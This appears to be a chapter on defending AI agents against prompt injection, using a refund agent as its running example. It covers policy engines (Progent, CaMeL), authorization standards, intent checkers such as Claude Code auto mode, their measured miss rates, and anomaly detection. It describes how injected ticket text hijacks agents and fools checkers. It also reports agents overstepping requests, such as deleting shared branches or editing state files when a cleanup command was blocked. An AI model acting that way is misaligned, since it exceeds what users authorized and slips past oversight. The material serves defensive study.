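Tracking the origin of every value takes a lot of engineering. A cruder rule, included in the elastic permissions in the previous section, is that no single agent may combine private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. This combination is sometimes called the lethal trifecta. An attacker needs all three to steal data through an agent, with untrusted content to deliver the instructions, private data to take and a way to send it out.

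The refund agent has all three. It reads tickets, looks up customers' orders and addresses, and sends email. The retailer could remove the third by having ordinary software fill in a fixed template with the order number and amount and send it to the address on record. The model would decide only whether to send the email, so an attacker could get almost no stolen data out through it.

It is hard to decide what counts as communication under the rule. Díaz and colleagues point out that an agent can leak data by visiting a web address that contains the data, or by putting that address in an image link that the user's browser then loads. Even a tool that only reads web pages can therefore leak data. The rule also doesn't prevent the $10,000 refund, which requires untrusted content and the ability to make payments but no private data.

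### Progent: a policy for each task

A fixed rule such as the refund cap applies to every task, but many other limits only make sense for one. An agent needs the email tool to send Alice an update but not to summarize unread mail, where the tool would mainly help an attacker. In Progent, a system from Shi and colleagues, a language model writes a narrow policy for each task and ordinary software enforces it.

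Each rule in a Progent policy allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its parameters, such as "allow Slack messages when the recipient is alice". The engine checks the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and blocks any call that matches neither. A blocked call usually returns an error message with the reason, so the agent can continue the task.

Shi and colleagues walk through a request to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

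1. Before the agent has read anything, a model writes a policy from the user's request alone. It allows one search, for emails from Alice with that subject line.
2. The to-do list turns out to ask for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack. A model proposes a wider policy with three more tools, and this needs approval.
3. The agent learns the user's Slack name. The model proposes limiting Slack messages to that name, and the change takes effect at once.
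4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if it misleads the model that updates the policy, adding the email tool would widen the policy again, so it needs approval too.

An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a logical formula can ever be true, separates the third step from the others. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the solver checks whether

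A(new policy) ⊆ A(old policy)

and looks for a counterexample. For a change from "refund up to $149" to "refund up to $500", a refund of $150 is one. The solver accepts a change without approval only if no counterexample exists. This is the attenuation rule from the previous section, applied over time instead of along a chain of delegates. Shi and colleagues found that only 6% of policy updates in their tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, needed approval.

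The solver guarantees that permissions never grow unnoticed, but not that the first policy was sensible or that the person who approves an expansion reads it. In their main tests, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. Progent's low attack rates in those tests therefore come mostly from the policies the model wrote, and the solver's guarantee contributed little. With human reviewers the attack rate fell to zero, partly because the researchers assumed that these reviewers would reject any malicious address.

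### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, prevents untrusted text from reaching the part of the system that makes plans. It uses two models. The privileged model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program. The quarantined model reads untrusted content and answers questions about it, but has no tools. For a damaged-order ticket, the program might be:

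```
ticket = read_next_ticket()
number = quarantined_model("Which order is this about?", ticket)
order  = look_up_order(number)
refund(order.id, order.total)
send_email(order.customer_address, "We have refunded your order.")
```

An interpreter, the software that runs the program line by line, keeps a label on every value that records where it came from. The hidden demand for $10,000 reaches the quarantined model, but the program never asks that model for an amount, so the demand can't change the refund amount. An attacker can still influence the data by naming someone else's order in the ticket, which the program would then refund. CaMeL guards against this by checking each tool call against policies, such as a rule that the order must belong to the person who sent the ticket.

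Under the guarantee defined in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026), untrusted data may affect which branch of the program runs but can't add a step that the program doesn't contain. If the program is "refund if damaged, otherwise reply", a customer can still get a refund by lying about the damage.

This design makes the system less flexible. The privileged model has to plan without seeing what the tools return, so developers must describe the format of each tool's output in advance. If the ticket turns out to concern a gift that the customer wants to exchange, the program has no line to handle that. Strict policies limit the system further. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes a default that rejects any call whose parameters derive from untrusted data. That default would block the third line of the program above, since the order number comes from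 the ticket. Tallam and Miller also estimate that the second model roughly doubles the number of model calls.

### Security against finished tasks

AgentDojo gives an agent 97 harmless tasks and creates several hundred attack cases by hiding instructions in the material the agent reads. Shi and colleagues also used Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten other agent scenarios. *AgentSys* (2026) and *SecureClaw* (2026) each present a competing defense and compare it with reruns of the older systems. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on MultiAgentDojo, their version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, and measured the loss of completed tasks on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial work.

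| System | Test | Run by | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | Shi and colleagues, 2025 | 1.0%, down from 39.9% | About as many as without it |
| Progent | ASB, GPT-4o | Shi and colleagues, 2025 | 3.9%, down from 70.3% | About as many as without it |
| Progent | AgentDojo | *SecureClaw*, June 2026 | At least 20 of 629 | 59 of 97 |
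| CaMeL | AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | *AgentSys*, February 2026 | 0% | 30%, under half the undefended rate |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo | *SecureClaw*, June 2026 | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 |
| CaMeL on each agent | MultiAgentDojo, average of five models | Peters-Gill and colleagues, October 2026 | 0.2%, down from 12.9% | 21.6 points fewer, on AssetOpsBench |

CaMeL did better in its early result than in the reruns, completing 67% of AgentDojo tasks according to Tallam and Miller. Part of the gap may come from the adapters that *SecureClaw* used to fit both systems to the same test, since developers have little reason to tune a rival system. The choice of model probably matters more, because a small model such as GPT-4o-mini has trouble writing a correct program for data it hasn't seen. In the October tests, the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost an average of 13.4 points on AssetOpsBench,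 compared with 21.6 for all five models. If that trend continues, CaMeL's main drawback will shrink as models improve.

Stronger models also make CaMeL's benefit harder to measure. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in MultiAgentDojo without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL could only reduce the number of tasks it completed. Peters-Gill and colleagues don't conclude that the model is immune, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed and other researchers have broken every frontier model they tested with adaptive attacks. The case for using CaMeL with a strong model rests on how CaMeL works, and the benchmark can't add much evidence for it.

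Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that, of five defenses that had stopped almost all of a benchmark's fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini, only Progent still worked once the attacks could adapt.

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that a group of agents can be insecure even when CaMeL protects each member, because text that one agent treats as untrusted data can reach another as an instruction. Every attack that still succeeded in their tests crossed between agents in this way. When they required agents to pass instructions and untrusted data to each other separately, no attack succeeded, but the change lowered the task completion rate on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points on average. In May, Qu and colleagues had credited CaMeL with fully preventing injected instructions from choosing an agent's actions. The later results limit that claim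 to a single agent.

Shi and colleagues connected Progent to LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK, two common toolkits for building agents, and to OpenHands, a finished coding agent. The attack success rate stayed around 1%, but these were benchmark runs, not real-world use. Commercial products have so far adopted the simpler part of the idea, a policy engine that checks tool calls before they run.

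### Policy languages and standards

Companies can write their rules in an existing language. Cedar is an open-source language for authorization rules, and AWS uses it in the policy product for its agent platform. A team can describe a rule in plain English, let a model translate it into Cedar, and review the result. Open Policy Agent is a general-purpose policy engine with its own language, Rego. Tallam and Miller recommend it as a replacement for CaMeL's original policies, which are separate Python functions for each tool. They expect that in a company with hundreds of tools, such functions would become duplicated and inconsistent, and nobody could audit them centrally.

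Two standards deal with the connections around the engine. AuthZEN, a working group of the OpenID Foundation, standardized the messages between the enforcement point and the decision point. The foundation's members approved the result in January 2026 by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions, as Jordan (2026) reports in *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved*. A question about the damaged order could look like this:

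```
subject:   agent "refund-agent"
action:    "refund", amount 149
resource:  order "58213"
context:   refunded today 1788
```

The decision point answers `true` or `false` and may add further information. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) leaves the rule language and the decision point's memory to whoever builds the engine. Many engines have no memory, so the example includes the amount refunded so far today. An enforcement point may also send many questions in one message, and the standard treats them as independent. A batch of 100 refunds could therefore get 100 answers of `true` unless either side adds up the amounts.

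The format has no direct way to express "ask". A decision point can answer `false` and add that the call needs approval, much like the specification's example of refusing a request and asking for a stronger login. This fails safely because an enforcement point that can't interpret the addition still blocks the call. Answering `true` with a condition is riskier because the standard allows but doesn't require the enforcement point to reject an answer it can't fully interpret.

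The Agent Control Standard specifies where in an agent's operation a check can step in. Version 0.1.0 came out in May 2026, according to Fogel (2026), whose company helped found the standard. In September the project moved to OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* is meant to let a company write its controls once and enforce them on different agent platforms. The project's documentation for the *Agent Control Standard* defines 16 hooks, points where the platform must pause and consult a separate guardian program. They include the start of a session, a user's message, a tool call and its result. The guardian's possible responses are allow, deny, modify, ask and defer.

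The standard requires only a core set of features. Labels that record where data came from, which CaMeL-style rules depend on, are optional, so a platform can conform to the standard and still be unable to run such rules. A guardian that needs the labels may refuse the session.

*AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) argues that the two standards work together. The hook intercepts the call, and AuthZEN passes the authorization request to the engine. Bhushan wants the request to include the task and the chain of people and agents who authorized it. AuthZEN has one slot for the subject, so the employee behind the refund agent has to go into an optional field, and the engine will consider her only if a rule checks that field.

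Microsoft's Agent Control Specification is a separate specification with the same initials and a similar purpose. Microsoft presents it as the missing layer that makes languages such as Rego usable for agents.

### What fixed rules miss

Somebody has to write the rules and keep them current. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, a 2026 analysis that covers Progent, notes that Progent's guarantees hold only as far as its policies are correct and complete, and that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand. Progent uses a model to write them, but the model can also make mistakes, and the engine enforces a mistaken policy as consistently as a correct one.

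Vague requests make good rules harder to write. The support employee asked the agent to "handle the new tickets", which lets the tickets' contents determine what the agent does. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded far more often on such requests than on those that named the action. Progent would need either a broad starting policy for such a request or repeated approvals.

Some harmful actions break no rule. For example, a customer who describes an undamaged lamp as shattered can get a refund that passes every check. Qu and colleagues use the term "judgment integrity" for resistance to this kind of influence, and find that neither Progent nor CaMeL provides it. Their example is an agent that reviews scientific papers and gives a higher score to one that claims to be the best in its field. Progent and CaMeL also don't check that a tool does only what its description says, so a refund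 tool with hidden code that copies customer records would run as usual.

Another gap is that Progent checks tool calls but not the agent's written answers. Tallam and Miller raise the same problem with CaMeL. They point out that a document can tell the reader to forward a file to an outside address, the agent can repeat this instruction in a summary, and an employee may then follow it.

Even a well-written rule can fail when a harmful call looks exactly like a legitimate one. Suppose the retailer lets its agent email invoices, and two calls arrive, each sending the invoice for order 58213 to an accountant's address outside the company. The customer requested one, but someone else planted the request for the other in a ticket and controls the address. The tool, attachment and recipient are identical, so a rule that checks only these must either block both emails, including the one the customer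 wanted, or allow both and leak the invoice. The retailer can restrict invoices to the address on record and accept some complaints, or it can add a check that reads the ticket and the employee's request before the email is sent.

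## Judging whether an action matches what the user asked for

The check that the invoice needs is intent evaluation. It involves three questions that are easy to confuse:

- Permission: does the agent have the right to do this? Tokens and the policy engine settle that.
- Relevance: does the action serve the user's request? If a ticket mentions two orders and the agent refunds the undamaged one, it stays within its permissions but doesn't help the customer.
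- Authorization: did the user agree to this way of doing it?

Authorization is the hardest to judge. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the company's log involving its coding agent, Claude Code. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of a project's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. It had permission to delete branches, and deleting old ones was relevant to the request. But the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

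A checker has to infer what the user meant from evidence such as the wording of the request, the user's settings and earlier approvals. The wording can be ambiguous, as in "clean up old branches," which can be read in more than one way.

### Asking the user

The simplest intent check is to show the user the action and wait for approval. Users know what they meant, so in principle asking them is the best check. Claude Code originally did this by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of the prompts, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

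Most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the permission prompts. An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, once in each session, changed the text of a permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline called approval fatigue.

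Anthropic sells the automated alternative, so it has a commercial interest in these results. The testers had none of their own code at stake, so a developer guarding a production database would probably do better than 13.6%. The low stakes don't explain the drop from 17% to 5%, because they were the same all session.

People also find ways to avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff had told Codex, the company's coding agent, to run any command beginning with "python" without asking. Such a rule lets the agent run almost any program.

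People do push back on questions they can judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, but only 3% of individual permission requests. This is a reason to ask rarely, and about decisions instead of commands. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes this approach in Google's browser, whose agent is designed to pause before purchases, payments and messages. The refund agent's $200 threshold also gives the reviewer a decision they can judge, provided that the screen shows the order total and the complaint next to the amount.

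### A model as the checker

A model-based checker takes over the questions that people would answer by reflex. For the $149 refund, it would work like this:

1. The enforcement point holds the call and applies the fixed rules first. A $10,000 refund stops here, so no model has to consider it.
2. Ordinary software assembles the checker's input, which consists of the task ("handle the new tickets"), the record of earlier actions (read a ticket, looked up order 58213) and the proposed call (refund order 58213, $149).
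3. A separate model reads this input along with instructions on how to judge it.
4. The model returns a verdict and a reason, such as "block: the order belongs to a different customer".
5. If the verdict is "allow", the call runs. If it is "block", the agent receives the reason and can try something else, and repeated blocks bring in a person.

Giving the agent a reason for a refusal lets it continue working. At OpenAI, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of the refusals. But a second attempt also gives a bad call another chance to get through, because the checker is non-deterministic. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran five defenses on identical inputs, and the defenses repeated only 91% to 98% of their verdicts. Claude Code therefore stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

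### What the checker gets to read

Designers often give the checker only part of what the agent saw, because anything that misled the agent may mislead the checker too.

| Checker | User's messages | Agent's calls | Agent's reasoning | Tool results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| AlignmentCheck (Meta) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Task Shield | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

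Hostile text comes in through tool results. If the checker never reads them, instructions hidden in them can't influence it directly. Anthropic's engineers argue that the checker rarely needs to read them. If a file contains an instruction to post the user's passwords to a web address and the agent tries to do it, the action conflicts with the user's request regardless of what prompted it.

Anthropic also removes the agent's explanations from the checker's input, because an agent can produce a persuasive but false one, such as that the user implicitly approved the action earlier. When its engineers put explanations and tool results back in, the checker did worse on their tests. A version that also removed the user's messages missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

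Meta made the opposite choice about reasoning. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, note that agents often state their motives outright, for example that they are transferring money because a website told them to. A checker that reads this reasoning can catch the hijacking before the agent makes any harmful call.

One of Meta's published examples shows the danger of relying on such explanations. A user wants some Halloween costumes, and the attacker plants the text "I want to start over" in a search result, along with a request for a list of saved apartments. The agent then reasons that the user has changed their request, which is wrong but sounds reasonable. All six models Meta tried as checkers flagged the call, though the smallest gave an unrelated reason.

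Withholding tool results can leave the checker unable to judge whether an action matches the request. In Anthropic's example, an agent tries to cancel "job abc123", and the checker can't tell whether the agent found that name in a real search or made it up. Similarly, if the refund agent's checker sees only "handle the new tickets" and "refund order 58213, $149", it can't tell which order the ticket is about, so it would approve a refund on the wrong order as easily as one on the right order.

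A middle course is to have ordinary software give the checker selected facts. Anthropic now tells its checker whether a code repository is public and, before a command that would discard unsaved changes, whether there are any. For a refund, the software could look up the order's total, its owner and the account that sent the ticket, and pass on only those fields.

### Checking relevance: AlignmentCheck, Task Shield and DRIFT

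AlignmentCheck is an experimental part of LlamaFirewall, Meta's open-source set of protections for agents. After each action, it gives a language model the user's goal, the agent's earlier steps and the latest action, and the model judges whether the action serves an unintended goal. In a published example, a user asks an agent to visit two named websites and send feedback to their owners. AlignmentCheck passes the visit to the first site and flags a visit to a third site that the user never mentioned. The checks took 0.9 and 1.5 seconds.

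The model's instructions include "When in doubt, assume the action is not misaligned", and an action passes if it is merely related to the goal. This leniency avoids blocking the intermediate steps that any task requires, but it would probably also allow the branch deletion and a refund on the wrong order, since both relate to the request.

Task Shield, introduced by Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, turns relevance into a score. A language model extracts every instruction from each message, including the agent's plans and the text that tools return. For an instruction e and each of the user's tasks t₁, t₂ and so on, it estimates a contribution c between 0 and 1, and adds up the results:

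C(e) = c(e, t₁) + c(e, t₂) + …

If the total score is zero, Task Shield treats the instruction as misaligned. It stops the call or warns the agent, and reminds the agent of the user's goals. If the user wants to book a meeting room, checking which rooms are available scores high because the booking depends on it, even though the check doesn't reserve a room. If the user asks to share the project budget, a search through recent files gets a medium score because it is a reasonable attempt. An email to Bob when the user asked for one to Alice should score zero.

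A cutoff of zero is also permissive. Any refund contributes something to "handle the new tickets" and would pass, so the amount and the order need a separate check.

Meta and the Task Shield researchers, Jia and colleagues, both tested their checkers on AgentDojo. With GPT-4o as the agent, Task Shield cut successful attacks from 47.7% to 2.1% and raised the share of tasks the agent finished under attack from 50.1% to 69.8%. It did worst on the banking tasks, where 6.25% of attacks still worked. Jia and colleagues ran each task once, on one benchmark and one family of models, and warn that attacks adapted to Task Shield may succeed more often.

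In *DRIFT* (2025), one model reads the user's request and writes down the expected sequence of tool calls and a checklist for their parameters. For a refund, the sequence might be to read the ticket, look up the order, refund it and email the customer. If the agent departs from this sequence, for example by trying to check the courier's records, a second model decides whether to allow it. This makes DRIFT more flexible than CaMeL, whose program can't gain a step once it is running, but the second model can be wrong. Another component removes from the agent's memory any instructions that conflict with the user's request.

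### Checking authorization: Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts with a checker. Anthropic opened it to users in 2026 and began making it the default in August. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Many calls skip the checker. Tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, run immediately. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately, because developers can review and reverse them through version control. All other calls go to the checker, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder.

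The checker works in two stages. In the first, a model answers only yes or no, with instructions to lean toward blocking. If it flags a call, the same model reviews the call again, reasoning step by step. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary calls, and the second cut that to 0.4%. But the second stage also overturned some correct blocks, which raised the miss rate on real cases of overeager behavior, in which the agent did more than the user wanted, from 6.6% to 17%.

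Auto mode's rule for authorization is much stricter than AlignmentCheck's rule for relevance. Anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. The question "Can we fix this?" doesn't authorize a fix. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the checker should block the cancellation, because the job may belong to someone else.

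Even so, in most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined, the checker recognized the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had approved the action. In one case, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. In others, it took one earlier approval as approval for similar actions. The engineers tried rewording the checker's instructions, but every change they tried did more harm than good.

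Auto mode gives a lot of weight to the user's words. To test its verdicts, Sharma and colleagues instructed the agent to propose particular calls. When they put the instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call, so they had to move it to the system prompt to get meaningful verdicts. This behavior is mostly correct, since a user who asks for something has authorized it. But it also means that anyone who can get text into the user's message can authorize actions.

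When one agent hands work to another, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so every task the second agent receives looks authorized. Auto mode therefore checks the task when it is delegated, while the record still shows that an agent chose it.

### How often checkers are wrong

A checker's miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. A single accuracy figure would hide the difference, because harmful actions are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful. A checker with a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false alarm rate would stop about eight of the ten and block about 40 harmless actions, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes. False alarms also add up over a long task. At 0.4% per action, a session with 100 checked actions has about a one-in-three chance of at least one.

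Auto mode's 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic's August report gives two newer figures. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed to testers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote synthetic attacks to help Anthropic harden the checker, and the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the improvement must be general, because Apollo kept some attacks secret and auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed.

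Codex's version, Auto-review, checks fewer actions because Codex normally works in a sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside it. A separate reviewer agent judged the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found another way in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the main agent keeps the same network and filesystem limits, and only the approver changes.

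| Checker | Harmful actions in the test | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 52 real overeager actions | 17% | 0.4% of ordinary calls |
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic data thefts | 5.7% | 0.4% of ordinary calls |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | Commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% | Not reported |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | Apollo's synthetic attacks | 7% | Not reported |
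| Codex Auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% | About 0.9% of requests users had approved |
| Codex Auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% | About 0.9% of requests users had approved |
| AlignmentCheck, 2025 | Meta's own hijacking tests | Under 17% | 2.5% |
| AlignmentCheck, 2025 | AgentDojo attacks that had succeeded | 16% | 10% of completed tasks |

The developers produced or commissioned every figure in the table. The last row follows from Meta's results on recorded runs, where AlignmentCheck cut successful attacks from 17.6% to 2.9% but also lowered task completion from 47.7% to 43.1%. The false alarm rate is higher in that row because one mistaken flag at any step counts against the whole task.

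Independent tests found higher error rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests for server and deployment work. The requests had a clear goal but left open how far the agent could go or how much risk it could take. Of the actions it evaluated, auto mode's checker missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Including actions that skipped the checker, auto mode missed 81% of those that went too far. Over a third of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project folder, which skip the checker. For instance, when the usual cleanup command was unavailable, agents got the same effect by editing the files that recorded the system's state.

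Ji and colleagues point out that their test doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% figure, because they deliberately chose hard requests. The test also predates the hardening with Apollo. But people often write vague requests, so the gap between the two results matters in practice.

In September, Sharma and colleagues generated thousands of calls that AgentDojo's harmless tasks didn't need and tested whether five defenses would allow each one. They gave a harmless lookup a weight of 1 and an irreversible payment a weight of 27. Auto mode allowed 30% of the unneeded calls by weight, not much better than the 36% allowed by a simple list of the tool names each task requires. It refused only 1.3% to 2.5% of authorized calls.

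Part of that 30% reflects a difference in purpose, since auto mode exists to stop dangerous actions, not every unnecessary one. But auto mode allowed every call needed for 74 of the 581 AgentDojo attacks that the researchers could test on it. Permission Assistant, a research system that judges each call from the user's request alone, used the same underlying model and allowed 8% by weight. It refused 5.4% of the entitled calls that auto mode was also tested on, and it lowered agents' task completion rate by 11 percentage points, compared with 3 for auto mode. The two systems seem to make different tradeoffs between safety and friction.

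### The refund ticket and the four integrity properties

Checkers need a standard to judge actions against, and Qu and colleagues propose one called intent-to-execution integrity. They compare an agent to a compiler, the software that turns a programmer's code into machine instructions. Just as a correct compiler preserves the meaning of the code, a secure agent should preserve the user's intent in the actions it takes. The standard has four parts.

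| Property | What it requires | A violation in the refund example | Defenses that enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction integrity | Every action traces back to an authenticated user's instruction | The agent refunds $10,000 because hidden text says so | CaMeL fully; Task Shield, DRIFT and Progent partly |
| Data flow integrity | Data goes only where its origin allows | The email contains another customer's address | CaMeL fully; Progent as far as its policies specify; Task Shield and DRIFT partly |
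| Judgment integrity | Irrelevant content doesn't sway decisions | A complaint succeeds because it praises the shop | None of these four; filters that remove injected text help partly |
| Tool integrity | Each tool does only what its description says | The refund tool secretly copies customer records | None of these four; sandboxes and audits of third-party tools help partly |

Qu and colleagues argue that the four kinds of integrity together are enough. At any step, an agent either reasons about data, builds a tool call or runs a tool. Judgment integrity protects the reasoning, instruction and data flow integrity protect the call, and tool integrity protects the tool's execution. Their argument covers attacks but not the agent's own mistakes. For example, an agent that confuses two orders in a ticket may violate none of the four.

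Instruction integrity allows users to delegate. If someone says "follow this recipe", the recipe's steps count as authorized within that scope. "Handle the new tickets" delegates some authority to each ticket, and the retailer has to decide how much. The retailer can reasonably let the customer ask for a refund and name an order. The customer's account determines whether the order is theirs, and the money goes back to the original payment method. The order record sets the maximum amount, so text in the ticket can start a refund but can't raise the limit.

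The retailer can write this division into the checker's instructions once, so the employee doesn't have to state it in every request. The policy engine should handle any part that is a plain comparison, such as checking the amount against the order total. The checker handles the rest, such as judging whether the complaint describes damage at all.

Some tasks have no trusted record to consult. In one that Sharma and colleagues use, a landlord's notice raises the rent by 100, to 1,200, and the user asks the agent to adjust the payment. The notice is the only source for the amount, and attackers can plant text in it. The researchers tested several defenses on the correct amount and three wrong ones. Progent allowed all four, while CaMeL blocked all four, including the correct one. Auto mode allowed 1,200 and blocked payments of 0 and 0.01. The agent never proposed the third wrong amount, so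 auto mode gave no verdict on it. Auto mode doesn't read the notice, so it probably rejected 0 and 0.01 because they make no sense as rent, and it might well have allowed 1,300.

Judgment integrity has a precise form. If q is the request, d the data the agent must read, and J the resulting decision, then adding irrelevant material δ should change nothing:

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

Flattery in a ticket is irrelevant to the refund decision, but a false claim that the lamp arrived broken is relevant, because the correct decision depends on whether the claim is true. A customer can therefore get a refund by lying, even from an agent that satisfies the equation. Evidence from outside the ticket, such as a photo or the courier's report, would help more than a better checker.

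### When the checker believes the ticket

Text that misleads an agent can also mislead its checker. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) criticizes defenses that check whether a piece of text looks like an injection, since an attacker can reword it. It is better to check whether the agent's next action follows from the user's task. The paper also criticizes Task Shield for having no step that checks the next action, but Jia and colleagues' own description says that Task Shield scores every tool call. Still, the paper describes an attack that presents the injection as urgent data the system is expected to pass on, and this attack threatens any checker that reads tool results.

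Removing tool results blocks some of the attacker's text, but the proposed call can still contain it. For example, the agent might copy "approved by the store manager" from the ticket into the refund tool's "reason" field. Software can drop such fields or label them as unverified. AlignmentCheck is more exposed because it reads the agent's reasoning, which may repeat parts of the ticket, so Meta recommends first scanning its input for known attack phrases. During OpenAI's tests, attackers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues say that it offers no guarantee of security.

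Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the checker works, because only 0.09% succeeded on average against the latest Claude models with no checks. The same tests are more informative about Auto-review, which cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 5.8%. OpenAI has since released a new version. Claude and GPT models may also differ in how they fail when a model from the same family checks them, as a later section discusses.

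For a few actions, Anthropic no longer treats evidence of consent as enough. Auto mode should refuse to send code or secrets to an outside party even if the user appears to have asked for it. A user who wants to do so must leave auto mode or run the command by hand. The retailer could treat changes to customers' payment details the same way, so that no wording in a ticket or request could get the agent to make them.

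## Detecting abnormal behavior across sessions

An attacker opens forty accounts with the retailer, buys a $30 lamp from each with the same credit card, and reports every lamp as shattered. Each refund matches its order and each complaint sounds plausible, so the policy engine and the intent checker can approve all forty. On a quiet day, the running total of $1,200 also stays below the $2,000 threshold for human review. The fraud is visible only when someone compares the refunds and finds that forty went to one card within an hour.

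Anomaly detection software compares what agents do with a baseline, a description of normal behavior that engineers write by hand or derive from past logs, and flags departures from it. The order of calls can matter as much as their rate. *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2026) gives the example of one agent that queries a database, another that compresses the result and a third that uploads it to an outside server, each of which is ordinary office work on its own. Other departures worth checking include an email to a domain that no agent has written to before and a lookup that returns 3,000 customer records when most return one.

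Some attacks stretch over weeks. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, points out that text planted in an agent's long-term memory can affect an unrelated session much later. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests attacks that build up across sessions, and most published detectors score one session at a time, so their results are weak evidence of how well they would catch such attacks.

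### From log entry to alert

The process has five steps:

1. The enforcement point records every call, with the time, the agent, the session, the tool, its parameters and the response.
2. Software turns the records into features, which are numbers that describe behavior. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, uses 51 of them, covering timing, the order of steps, the choice of tools and the flow of data. In one example, a web agent with a hidden malicious function reads 47 files where a normal one reads three.
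3. The software compares the features with the baseline for that agent.
4. It computes an anomaly score, which is higher for less expected behavior.
5. If the score crosses a threshold, an alert goes to an analyst or to software that can restrict the agent, which the next section covers.

A simple score uses only the order of the tools. From past logs, the retailer counts how often each tool follows each other tool, which gives a probability P for every step. The score of a session is the negative logarithm of the probability of its whole sequence:

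S = −Σ ln P(next tool | current tool)

Say the refund agent's logs give these figures:

| Current tool | Next tool | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Read ticket | Look up order | 0.80 |
| Look up order | Refund | 0.50 |
| Refund | Email customer | 0.90 |
| Refund | Look up another order | 0.02 |

In an ordinary session, the agent reads a ticket, looks up the order, refunds it and emails the customer. This sequence has a probability of 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.36, so its score is 1.0. In a hijacked session, the agent reads one ticket but looks up and refunds three orders before it sends the email. That sequence has a probability of 0.000036 and a score of 10.2. With the threshold at 8, only the hijacked session raises an alert.

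A step that never occurred in the logs has a probability of zero, which makes the score infinite. Engineers usually avoid this by adding one to every count. If the logs hold 10,000 refunds and five tools could follow each one, a step never seen before gets a probability of 1 in 10,005 and adds 9.2 to the score. The score also grows with length, so a session that handles ten ordinary tickets reaches 10.2 as well. Dividing by the number of steps corrects for length but can hide one strange step in a long session. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) reports this weakness in detectors that average over steps. For the refund agent, scoring each ticket separately is simpler.

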